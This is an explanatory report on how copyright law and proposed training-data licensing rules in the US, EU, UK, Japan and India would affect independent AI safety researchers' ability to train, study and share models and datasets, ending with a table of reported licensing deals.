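# How Training-Data Licensing Rules Would Affect Who Can Do Independent AI Safety Research

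## What is training-data licensing, and what does independent safety research need?

Training-data licensing means asking rights holders for permission, or paying them, before using their books, articles, computer code, images and other works to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some large developers already buy licences from publishers and websites by private agreement. A licence requirement would legally oblige developers to get permission or pay. Whether existing law already requires this is disputed. More than 70 copyright cases about AI had reportedly begun in American courts by March 2026, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and several governments are reconsidering their own law.

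The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) reports that some people fear a licensing requirement would throttle the technology, because nobody could license works in the volume and variety that leading models need. Others fear that unlicensed training will use artists' work against their will to make products that compete with it. The outcome also matters for independent safety research, which is the study of the risks and behaviour of AI models by people who do not work for the developer, such as academics, nonprofits and public institutes. What these researchers can study depends on what developers build and release, and on what the researchers can afford to build themselves.

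### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The weights start out random, so the untrained network produces gibberish. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, gives them useful values by having the network repeatedly predict text. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. The network receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

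In the U.S. Copyright Office's example, a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, training makes the word "people" more likely after the words "there are few". Training makes the same kind of adjustment at every position in the passage, and then in the next batch of passages. If p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the network gives to the true token at position t, training lowers the average of −log p over the text. The lower the probability the network gave to a true token, the more that token adds to the average, and a token given a probability of 1 adds nothing. The network learns grammar, facts and some ability to translate as by-products, because they all help to predict text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn this base model into something like a chatbot.

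A model's predictions generally improve with more text, as long as computing power keeps pace, so developers collect enormous amounts of text. One model that Google researchers described in 2022 learned from over 2 billion documents, including 4 million books.

### Where the copying happens

Copyright gives an author separate rights to control the copying of a work and its distribution to the public. It protects the author's expression but leaves the facts free for anyone to use. Training a model requires copying the expression, even if, as a developer might argue, the aim is mostly to extract facts and patterns.

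Developers first copy works when they download them, and they make more copies when they clean and filter the text. The Pile, an open collection of training text from the research group EleutherAI, deliberately includes some of its sources several times. The developer then copies the dataset to fast storage, and during training the system briefly loads works, or large parts of them, in batches. The weights may also contain copies. The U.S. Copyright Office reasons that if a model can reproduce a training text almost word for word when the text isn't in the prompt, the weights must contain it in some form, and copying them may then also infringe copyright. How often models memorise text in this way is disputed.

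Fewer people dispute that training involves copying. Most commenters to the Office who addressed the point accepted that collecting and preparing the data involves copying, and Maciej Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice that training involves acts of reproduction. But a developer that copies may not need a licence, because most legal systems permit some copying without one.

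Where the law requires a licence, the developer has to find out who holds the rights in each work before pretraining starts, agree terms with them, and leave out any work it cannot license. The investment firm a16z told the Office that nobody could identify the rightsholders for a very significant portion of web text. Publishers' and authors' groups answered that licensing markets are working and that many small payments add up. Both claims can be true, since a market can work well for newspapers and hardly at all for old forum posts.

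### Four choices that define a licensing rule

Licensing rules differ in whether consent must come first, who sets the price, what triggers payment, and who is exempt. The British and EU rules, which are in force, and two proposals illustrate the range. The UK government describes both sets of existing rules. The Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) covers India's proposal, a government working paper. The most recent of the four is Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper for the European Commission.

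| Rule | Consent | Who sets the price | What triggers payment | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK law | Opt-in | The parties, by negotiation | Copying | Data mining for non-commercial research |
| EU law | Opt-out | The parties, once a rightsholder objects | Copying | Scientific research |
| India's proposal | None: rightsholders cannot refuse | The state | Commercial launch | Developers that have not launched commercially |
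| Open Future's proposal | None for publicly available works; works behind paywalls still need a licence | The law, as a percentage of revenue | Commercial supply of the model | Research and open-source release |

An opt-in rule requires developers to get rightsholders' consent before training on their works, while an opt-out rule allows training unless the rightsholder objects. Works whose owners never express a view can therefore be used only under an opt-out. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief financed by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for data owners, and that no rule maximises both. He favours an opt-out with standard, machine-readable objections. When the British government consulted on an opt-out, most respondents rejected it. Many in the creative industries, who supplied most of the responses, called it impractical, while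 some AI developers and researchers thought it stricter than the rules abroad. The government no longer prefers it.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) catalogued deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that buyers and sellers mostly negotiate each one from scratch, one-to-one. That suits a company with a legal department better than a university laboratory. A collective licence, issued by a body that acts for many rightsholders, reduces the number of negotiations, though some worry that rightsholders who bargain together would break competition law. A statutory licence removes bargaining, because the law grants it, rightsholders cannot refuse, and a public body sets or approves the price. The U.S. Copyright Office has long been wary of statutory licences because they take away authors' right to control how others use their work, and it would keep them for exceptional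 cases in which the market cannot function. It also notes that disputes over rates can take years and cost the participants large sums, and it found little support for statutory licensing among rightsholders or technology companies.

How a license is priced matters to small buyers as much as how high the price is. If the fee is charged per work, the total grows with the size of the dataset, whoever is buying. A flat fee for a whole archive takes the largest share of the budget from the smallest buyer. If the fee is a share of revenue, a group with no revenue pays nothing.

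The effect on researchers also depends on what triggers payment. If copying does, a researcher owes money before the experiment begins, even for a model that will never leave the laboratory. If payment is due only at commercial launch, the researcher can train, test and publish without paying. This second rule depends on what counts as commercial, and Open Future concedes that it has not yet settled this for open models. It is unclear, for example, who, if anyone, would owe payment if a nonprofit released a model for free and a company then sold access to it.

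The last choice concerns the research exception, a rule that lets some researchers copy works for analysis without a licence. The exception may depend on who the researchers are or on the purpose of their research. Because copying and distribution are separate rights, permission to copy a text for analysis does not by itself allow them to share the copy with a colleague at another institution.

### Who does independent safety research, and with what access

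Independent safety researchers include academics, staff of public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and members of nonprofit or volunteer groups such as EleutherAI and LAION, which build open models and datasets. Some test finished models for dangerous abilities. Some work out what happens inside a network when it produces an answer (interpretability research). Some rebuild a model or repeat a training experiment with published data and code so that others can check the result (open replication).

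Specialists usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define these categories differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts inspecting a model's internal states as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses that term only for people who run someone else's model and hold its logs and prompts, and it classes both weights and training data as white-box. Copyright questions require separating weights from training data, which gives four levels of access: querying a model, downloading its weights, inspecting its training data, and training a model from scratch.

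Querying means sending prompts to a model and reading its answers. It is enough to test, for example, whether a model refuses to help a novice make a biological weapon, and whether it still refuses when the novice rewords the request. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this kind of black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Querying leaves the researcher dependent on the developer. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that outsiders often cannot verify which version of a model they are testing, and that the developer can withdraw access.

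Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, though its developer usually does not publish the training data. A researcher who has the weights can run the model privately, record the activity inside the network, and alter it. The researcher can then test whether a model that gives a false answer still contains the true one in its internal activity. The strongest models are closed, so independent researchers cannot study them this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an index for September 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

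A model may do well on a safety test because it behaves safely or because the test's questions and answers were in its pretraining data. The direct way to find out is to search that data, which requires a fully open model, one whose developer publishes the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). EleutherAI's Pythia models and the OLMo series are well-known examples, but they are exceptions. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Tan and colleagues argue that without the data and the details of post-training, outsiders can neither verify a developer's safety claims nor fully understand why a model behaves as it does.

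Researchers can't answer some safety questions by studying a finished model. For example, if a developer removes texts on dangerous pathogens before pretraining, researchers may want to know whether the model lacks that knowledge and whether someone can easily put it back. To test this cleanly, a researcher has to train two models from scratch that differ only in whether their training data includes those texts. Such experiments matter because, as Tan and colleagues observe, developers make critical safety decisions while choosing the data and pretraining the model, and those decisions are fixed before anyone can download the weights.

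### Where a licence requirement would fall

Prompting a model copies nothing from its training data. Downloading weights copies a file of numbers, which raises a copyright problem only if the file contains somebody's work. A licence requirement therefore directly affects only training from scratch, which requires copying works, and sharing a dataset, which gives copies to other people. Most safety research today involves neither, so on this view it would continue much as before.

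Outside researchers study models that developers have chosen to release, and a licence requirement may change those choices. A developer that fears claims over memorised text has a reason to keep its weights private, and sites that host weights have a reason to take them down. Developers also have a reason not to publish their lists of sources, which are useful to researchers but could also help rightsholders bring claims. Tan and colleagues report that unclear copyright status already makes it risky to share data. Licensing could also encourage openness. A developer with permission for everything in its dataset has less to hide, at least if its contracts let it say what it bought, and the creative industries that responded to the UK government strongly supported making developers disclose their sources. It is hard to tell from first principles which of these effects would be larger.

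Most outsiders already lack the computing power and talent to train a frontier model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It also takes engineers who know how to run such machines. A university that cannot train a frontier model today would be no less able to do so if it had to pay for text, so the question is what licensing would change for researchers who already face these limits.

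Licensing rules are most likely to affect groups below the frontier that can train small and medium-sized models. Several of the best-known open projects ran on public supercomputers, including BLOOM, an open language model that the BigScience collaboration trained in France. A grant of computer time would not cover a licence fee. Bengio and colleagues note that newer training methods have made many projects less dependent on large central facilities. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed price for data would take up a larger share of a small laboratory's budget.

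## When does the law require a licence, and are researchers exempt?

Training involves copying, so a developer needs a licence for copyrighted works unless an exception applies. American courts decide this case by case under a general standard called fair use. The EU, Britain and Japan have exceptions written into law that cover text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections of works. Indian courts are deciding whether an older list of permitted uses covers training. The law usually allows researchers to do more than companies, but how much more depends on where they work, who their partners are and what they do with the copies.

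### Fair use and the missing licence fee

Fair use is a defence, so an American developer can rely on it without asking permission first. A court considers the copying only if a rightsholder sues. Judges then weigh four factors from the Copyright Act, with no formula for combining them. Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) list these as the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied relative to the whole, and the likely effect on the potential market for the work. Nonprofit educational purposes help a defendant, and courts protect imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing.

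Lawsuits over AI have depended mostly on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. To assess purpose, judges ask whether the use is transformative, which roughly means that it does a different job from the original. Google's scanning of library books is the usual example, because Google copied the books to help people find them rather than to replace reading them. To assess market effect, judges ask what the rightsholder loses.

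A lost licence fee is harder to classify as harm than a lost sale. Suppose a publisher sells training licences and a developer trains on its articles without buying one. The developer owed the fee only if the training was not fair use, which is the question before the court. Counting the fee as harm assumes the answer, and it would let any rightsholder defeat a fair use defence by offering a licence. Lawyers call this the circularity problem. Rightsholders reply that the Act refers to the potential market for a work, that companies now pay for training licences, and that a developer shouldn't be able to destroy a market by refusing to take part in it.

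In the leading case on this point, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a scientist at the oil company Texaco had photocopied eight journal articles for his files. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that circularity was a danger, so it counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold photocopying licences, so the fees counted and Texaco lost. In 2006 the same court added that a rightsholder cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use, even if other people have paid them. Under these two rulings, a lost training fee counts only if training is not transformative.

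The Texaco reasoning also allows what the legal scholar James Gibson, writing in 2007, called doctrinal feedback. Companies that fear being sued buy licences they may not need, the purchases become evidence of a market, and courts then treat later users who don't pay as having harmed that market. Researchers are affected by this process but have no influence over it.

### Bartz and Kadrey

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the question two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, comparing it to people reading books to learn how to write, and that the scanning was lawful too.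 But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies, whatever it later did with them. Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion. He also accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to the fees from it.

Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, with far less enthusiasm. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria rejected their claim for lost licence fees as circular. He was much more concerned about what he called market dilution, in which a model trained on books produces so many competing books that the originals sell less, even if it never repeats a sentence from them. He expected this argument to defeat fair use in many future cases. But these authors had offered almost no evidence for it, and he stressed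 that his decision affected only them.

Chhabria didn't believe Meta's warning that a ruling against it would hold back the technology. He reasoned that companies that expect to earn billions from their models will find a way to pay for text if they need it as badly as they claim. He may well be right about Meta, but a university laboratory doesn't expect that kind of revenue.

Both judges sit in trial courts, whose rulings don't bind other judges. They agree that a lost training fee does not count as harm but disagree about dilution, which Alsup dismissed. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office instead concluded that lost licensing revenue should weigh against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to be feasible.

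### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, a US appeals court ruled for the first time on AI training and fair use, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled against the developer.

The court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes Ross as a small company that three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded after entering an IBM competition. Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' plain-language questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns. To train it to match passages to questions, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos,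 each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant.

The memo writers took many of their questions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. The memo writers could easily turn a headnote into a question, and the linked passage usually served as the "great" answer. Ross's own expert found that the memo questions for 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes and differed considerably from the opinions. The trial court reviewed those headnotes and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied.

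Montgomery-Reeves calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In her view, the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and the use was not fair because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She also points out that Ross's system was not generative and only returned existing passages.

The court's reasoning on the individual factors shows how far the decision might reach. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had argued that it used the headnotes only to train its software and that users never saw them. The judges looked instead at the finished product, which helped people find law, as Westlaw does. Copying less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes didn't help Ross either, because each headnote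 is a complete work and Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions. The court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying".

The last argument could also matter to AI developers that don't compete with Westlaw. They commonly defend training on copyrighted text on the grounds that there isn't enough other text. If researchers show that models trained only on openly licensed text are nearly as good, they weaken that defence for everyone, including other researchers.

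### What the appeals court held about a market for training data

The trial judge had gone further than the appeals court's stated holding. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, left most of the case to a jury in 2023. In February 2025 he changed his mind and rejected the fair use defence outright (Bibas 2025, *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*). He found that Ross had harmed the existing market for Westlaw and a potential market for Westlaw content as AI training data. It didn't matter to him whether Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own search tools, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). Bibas also put the burden of proof on Ross. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) notes that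 he faulted the company for not showing that no such market could exist, which is hard for anyone to show.

The two sides argued about this market again at the appeal hearing in June 2026. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Thomson Reuters cited as evidence of a market that Ross had paid a third party after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. Ross replied that no market existed because nobody else had used headnotes to train AI. Ross's obstacle was Thomson Reuters' refusal to sell, not the price. If the law requires a licence and a rightsholder is free to refuse one, the rightsholder can stop a project however much it is offered.

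The Third Circuit's stated holding rests on originality, similar purpose and direct competition, and it doesn't mention a market for training data. This fits Brinsa's account of the market analysis, in which Thomson Reuters won that factor because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Some press reports nevertheless say the court settled the licensing-market question. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, writes that it ruled out fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging, but the stated holding contains no such rule. An appeals court that affirms a decision does not adopt every reason the trial judge gave, so Bibas's sentence about a potential market remains one trial judge's view. Other courts may follow it, as they may follow Alsup or Chhabria.

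The decision fits the older cases fairly well. The circularity objection is much weaker when a use is barely transformative, and harm to Westlaw itself was enough to decide the case without resolving that objection. Sag thinks Bibas barely engaged with the case law, but even he concedes that the finding of market harm may not be unreasonable, given how openly Ross set out to replace Westlaw. Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for chatbots. Madigan (2026) takes the rightsholders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the ruling does fair use a disservice. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the pending AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

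### American researchers

The United States has no separate copyright exception for research with AI. Researchers rely on the same four fair-use factors as companies but have a stronger case. A safety researcher who trains a small model to study how it stores dangerous knowledge isn't selling anything or trying to replace the books in the dataset. The Copyright Office's 2025 report calls non-commercial research likely to be fair if its outputs don't reproduce the works. In *Texaco*, however, the court ruled against a company whose scientists copied works for research when they could have bought a licence.

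A research group can't be certain that its use is fair until a court rules, and few could afford to litigate that long. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, and the appeals court ruled five years later. If a group loses, a rightsholder who registered a work in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 for it without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the usual minimum of $750, damages for a dataset with ten thousand such books would be $7.5 million.

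Universities have some protection from these fixed damages. Courts must waive them if an employee of a nonprofit educational institution, library or archive copied the work as part of their job and had reasonable grounds to believe the copying was fair use. The waiver doesn't cover distributing the copies, and it doesn't extend to nonprofit laboratories that are not educational institutions. State universities are also constitutionally immune from most damages claims.

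Another law forbids breaking the digital locks on e-books and films, even when the use would otherwise be fair. Since 2021 an exemption has allowed researchers at nonprofit universities to break the locks for text and data mining, if the university owns the copies or has a licence without a time limit. Officials widened it in 2024 so that researchers at other universities can work on the resulting collection over a secure connection. Independent researchers cannot use the exemption, which officials have to renew every three years.

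### India

Indian law permits fair dealing with a work only for a closed list of purposes, such as private use and research, criticism, and the reporting of current events, whereas American law applies an open standard. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 for training on its articles and asked the court to order OpenAI to stop while the case continued.

On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to restrain OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call this the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model infringes copyright. Bansal treated the training as fair dealing (Kishor, 2026, *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*) and did not regard OpenAI's storage of the articles as infringement (Prasad, 2026, *'OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement'*). He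 also thought that an order against ChatGPT would irreparably harm the public. These findings are provisional, and a trial could end differently. Mishra, in *Delhi HC Refuses To Restrain OpenAI*, stresses that the judge found no infringement "at this stage".

Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Bansal also held that developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from many sources. This was a judge's prediction before trial rather than a finding based on evidence about prices. Thyagarajan presents the ruling as a disagreement with the Indian government's working paper on compulsory licensing, but the prediction concerns bargaining with many owners, and a single statutory licence would avoid most of that bargaining.

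ANI appealed in September, arguing that the judge had in effect applied American fair use under a statute that allows only fair dealing, as Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports. In November, OpenAI brought its own challenge over training carried out abroad. The July ruling also addressed whether Indian courts could hear the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* (2026), and OpenAI has long maintained that it has no servers in India.

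Where a model is trained matters because copyright law applies country by country. If Indian law doesn't cover copying on foreign servers, a licence requirement in India would bind Indian laboratories but not the large American developers. A company with data centres on several continents can also choose where to train, while a university usually has to use the computers its national funder provides.

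Indian researchers benefit from the July ruling while it stands. The statute names research among the permitted purposes, so an academic who trains a model to study it would seem to have a stronger claim than OpenAI. But this part of the statute excludes computer programs, and most language models learn partly from code.

### The European Union

EU law treats companies and research organisations differently. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right. For works on the open web, the reservation would normally be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires developers that put general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for respecting these reservations, and its preamble extends the duty to models trained elsewhere.

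Article 3, the research exception, lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research. They may keep the copies securely for later research, including checking their results. Rightsholders cannot opt out of the exception. To qualify, a research organisation must be a nonprofit, put all its profits back into research, or have a public mission that a member state recognises. It loses the exception if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

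German courts applied both articles to LAION, the nonprofit association that built one of the largest public image datasets, LAION-5B. The dataset consists of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a description, but not the images themselves. To check that the descriptions matched, LAION had to download the images temporarily, including a photograph by Robert Kneschke, who sued in Hamburg. The picture agency that displayed his photograph prohibited automated programs from downloading content in its terms of use.

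The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It held that building a dataset counts as scientific research even though the dataset contains no new discovery, because researchers can use it to make discoveries later. Kneschke pointed to LAION's connections with commercial AI companies, but he had not shown that any of them controlled LAION and got its results first. In December 2025 the appeals court in Hamburg upheld the result and found that LAION could also rely on the general exception. The agency's ban was written for human readers, and the judges were not persuaded that software in 2021 could have recognised it as an opt-out. They allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

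The LAION rulings are the most favourable court decisions European researchers have had, but they concern building a dataset, not training a model. In November 2025, a Munich court took a narrower view of the mining exception in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, holding that it does not cover song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised and could repeat. The EU's Court of Justice first received these questions in *Like Company v. Google*, a case brought by a Hungarian publisher. Advocate General Szpunar advised in that case that training involves reproduction, but his opinion does not bind the judges.

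### Britain and Japan

Britain has no data-mining exception for companies, so a commercial developer that trains there needs a licence for copyrighted text. In practice, the large developers train elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator. In 2025, Getty dropped the claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

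A 2014 exception in British copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The exception depends on the purpose of the research rather than the researcher's employer, so it covers an amateur doing non-commercial research but not a university scientist developing a product. Passing the copy to another person without permission, or using it for another purpose, infringes copyright.

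Japan comes closest to exempting everyone. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its copyright law has allowed people to use works in any way necessary, for profit or otherwise, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings the works express. Training a model to learn statistical patterns normally meets that test, but training one to imitate a particular artist's pictures may not. The exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the rightsholder. The government's standard example is copying a database that its owner already sells for data analysis. Japanese law thus takes the licensing market into account, but only where the owner sells a product for this purpose.

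| Rule | Who can rely on it | Commercial purpose | Can rightsholders opt out? | Can a contract remove it? | Sharing copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fair use | Anyone | Allowed, but counts against the user | No | Often; courts disagree | Needs its own justification |
| EU Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions | Only through limited partnerships | No | No | Very limited |
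| EU Article 4 | Anyone | Allowed | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| UK exception | Anyone | Not allowed | No | No | Forbidden without permission |
| Japan's Article 30-4 | Anyone | Allowed | No | Unsettled | Allowed for analysis |

### Lawful access and library contracts

The EU and British exceptions apply only to works that the researcher can lawfully access. These usually include pages on the open web and articles in journals to which a university subscribes, but not books from a pirate library. American law has no such condition, but how the copies were obtained can still defeat a fair use defence. In *Bartz*, the clearest example, Anthropic's training was lawful but its pirated library was not. In *Ross*, according to Brinsa, the court noted that employees had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login and a student account, and it held that this counted against the company if good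 faith matters at all. A researcher who borrows a friend's university password to collect journal articles would face the same objection.

Lawful access often comes with a contract. University libraries rent most of their electronic journals, and the publisher's terms may forbid bulk downloading or any use with AI. Librarians at the University of California warned in 2024 that publishers were asking for such clauses, and that the clauses would take away research uses that copyright law allows. A similar conflict arose in 2015, when Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, downloaded Elsevier articles in bulk to study how to detect fabricated data in psychology papers. His university subscribed to the articles, but he had to stop after Elsevier complained to the library.

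European and British law now protect some researchers from contract terms that forbid text and data mining, at least on paper. The EU directive makes any contract term that conflicts with Article 3 unenforceable, and the British exception works the same way. Article 4 has no such protection, so a European company, or a researcher who doesn't qualify for Article 3, has to obey the contract. Even when a term is unenforceable, the publisher keeps some control. It may limit download speeds to protect its servers, and it doesn't have to sell the university a subscription.

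American law has no general rule of this kind. A university that agreed not to use a database for AI can lose a lawsuit for breach of contract even if the copying was fair use. Some courts have held that copyright law overrides contract claims that are copyright claims in substance. In 2024, partly for this reason, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that had collected its public posts. Other courts enforce such terms, and few universities would risk the whole campus's access on the outcome of a lawsuit, so for many American academics the library's contract matters more than the four fair-use factors.

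### How the exceptions apply to actual research groups

Stable Diffusion, the image generator at the centre of Getty's lawsuit, came out of a partnership between a university laboratory and companies. Researchers at a Munich university and the company Runway developed the method, LAION supplied the dataset, and Stability AI paid for the computing. The EU directive's preamble expressly allows research organisations to keep their exception in public-private partnerships, so accepting a company's money or equipment doesn't disqualify them. They risk losing the exception if a contract gives a controlling partner the results before anyone else. British law is stricter because it requires a solely non-commercial purpose, which rules out a project that also aims at a product. In the United States, a company partner makes the use look more commercial, though Meta and Anthropic won on the question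 of training even though their purposes were entirely commercial.

EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, are nonprofits that publish model weights. Even if the training was lawful, it is disputed whether releasing the weights distributes copies of the training text. In Europe, a nonprofit that releases a general-purpose model to the public under a free licence is exempt from some of the AI Act's documentation requirements, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. American judges would probably count a free release in the nonprofit's favour when they consider its purpose. Chhabria's dilution argument could still apply, since a free model can flood a market with books as easily as a paid one. Companies may also build products on the released model, and critics call it data laundering when a nonprofit does the copying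 and a company makes the profit. No general rule settles how much the company's later use should count against the nonprofit.

Much early work on open language models came from unaffiliated researchers. Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, assembled Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that later became part of the Pile. The books came from a pirate site, so the British and EU exceptions would not have covered the copying. Unaffiliated researchers with lawfully obtained sources are well placed in Britain and Japan, where the exceptions don't depend on employment. The EU's Article 3 covers only organisations, so individuals must rely on Article 4, which lets rightsholders opt out. Germany's version of the research exception, however, also covers individuals who work non-commercially. Unaffiliated Americans can argue fair use, but they lack universities' lawyers and protection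 from damages.

*A group that wants to share its dataset* has the hardest time nearly everywhere outside Japan, because most exceptions cover making copies but not sharing them. German law lets non-commercial researchers give copies to a closed circle of collaborators and to individuals checking the work, but access must end when they finish. That would let one outside team verify an experiment, but it would not let the group offer the dataset as an open download. American fair use could in principle cover sharing, but a public file of complete books can substitute for the books themselves, which weighs against fair use. In August 2023 the site that hosted Books3 took it down after a complaint from a Danish rightsholders' group.

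LAION publishes links to images rather than the images themselves, which moves the legal problem to whoever follows the links. Each user makes new copies and needs an exception that applies where they work. Web pages also disappear or change, so two laboratories that download the images on the same LAION list a year apart get different datasets, and neither can repeat the other's experiment exactly.

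## What do training-data licences cost, and who gets them?

Developers have to buy permission when no copyright exception covers their copying, and so far nearly all the buyers have been companies. Their contracts are private, and most public information about them comes from company accounts, press releases and leaks to journalists, so large deals are easier to find than small ones. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) compiles 73 deals with some public record, most of them from 2022 to 2025. Only 16 had a published price, and the disclosed sums totalled $677.3 million. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73.

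### What buyers have paid

The table lists some of the best-documented deals, newest first. Most of the 2026 figures come from press reports gathered in *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list kept by the public-relations trade site Everything-PR. The most recent one comes from *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). The earlier figures come mainly from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas and from Jia and colleagues. Buyers and sellers have confirmed few of these sums.

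| Date | Seller | Buyer | Content | Reported sum | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2026 | Condé Nast | Meta | Magazines | Undisclosed | Multi-year |
| Nov 2026 | Associated Press | Anthropic (unconfirmed) | Live election results | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Sept 2026 | Publisher of the *Times of India* | OpenAI | News | About $5 million a year | Undisclosed |
| Sept 2026 | Indian Express Group | OpenAI | News | About $3 million a year | Undisclosed |
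| March 2026 | News Corp | Meta | News and archives | Up to $50 million a year | At least three years |
| July 2025 | SourceAudio | ElevenLabs and Music.AI | Songs | $10 million | Multi-year |
| May 2025 | *New York Times* | Amazon | News, recipes, sport | $20–25 million a year | Multi-year |
| Nov 2024 | HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title | Three years |
| May 2024 | News Corp | OpenAI | News and archives | Over $250 million, partly in credits | Five years |
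| Feb 2024 | Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year | Undisclosed |
| 2024 | Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | Academic journals and books | About $10 million | Undisclosed |
| 2024 | Wiley | Technology companies | Academic texts | $23 million or $44 million | Limited |
| 2024 | Freepik | Unnamed AI firms | About 200 million images | About $6 million | Undisclosed |
| Dec 2023 | Axel Springer | OpenAI | News | About $13 million a year | Three years |
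| 2021–24 | Shutterstock | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple | Images and video | $25–50 million per deal | Multi-year |

The two Wiley figures come from different catalogues, and the larger one may combine several deals.

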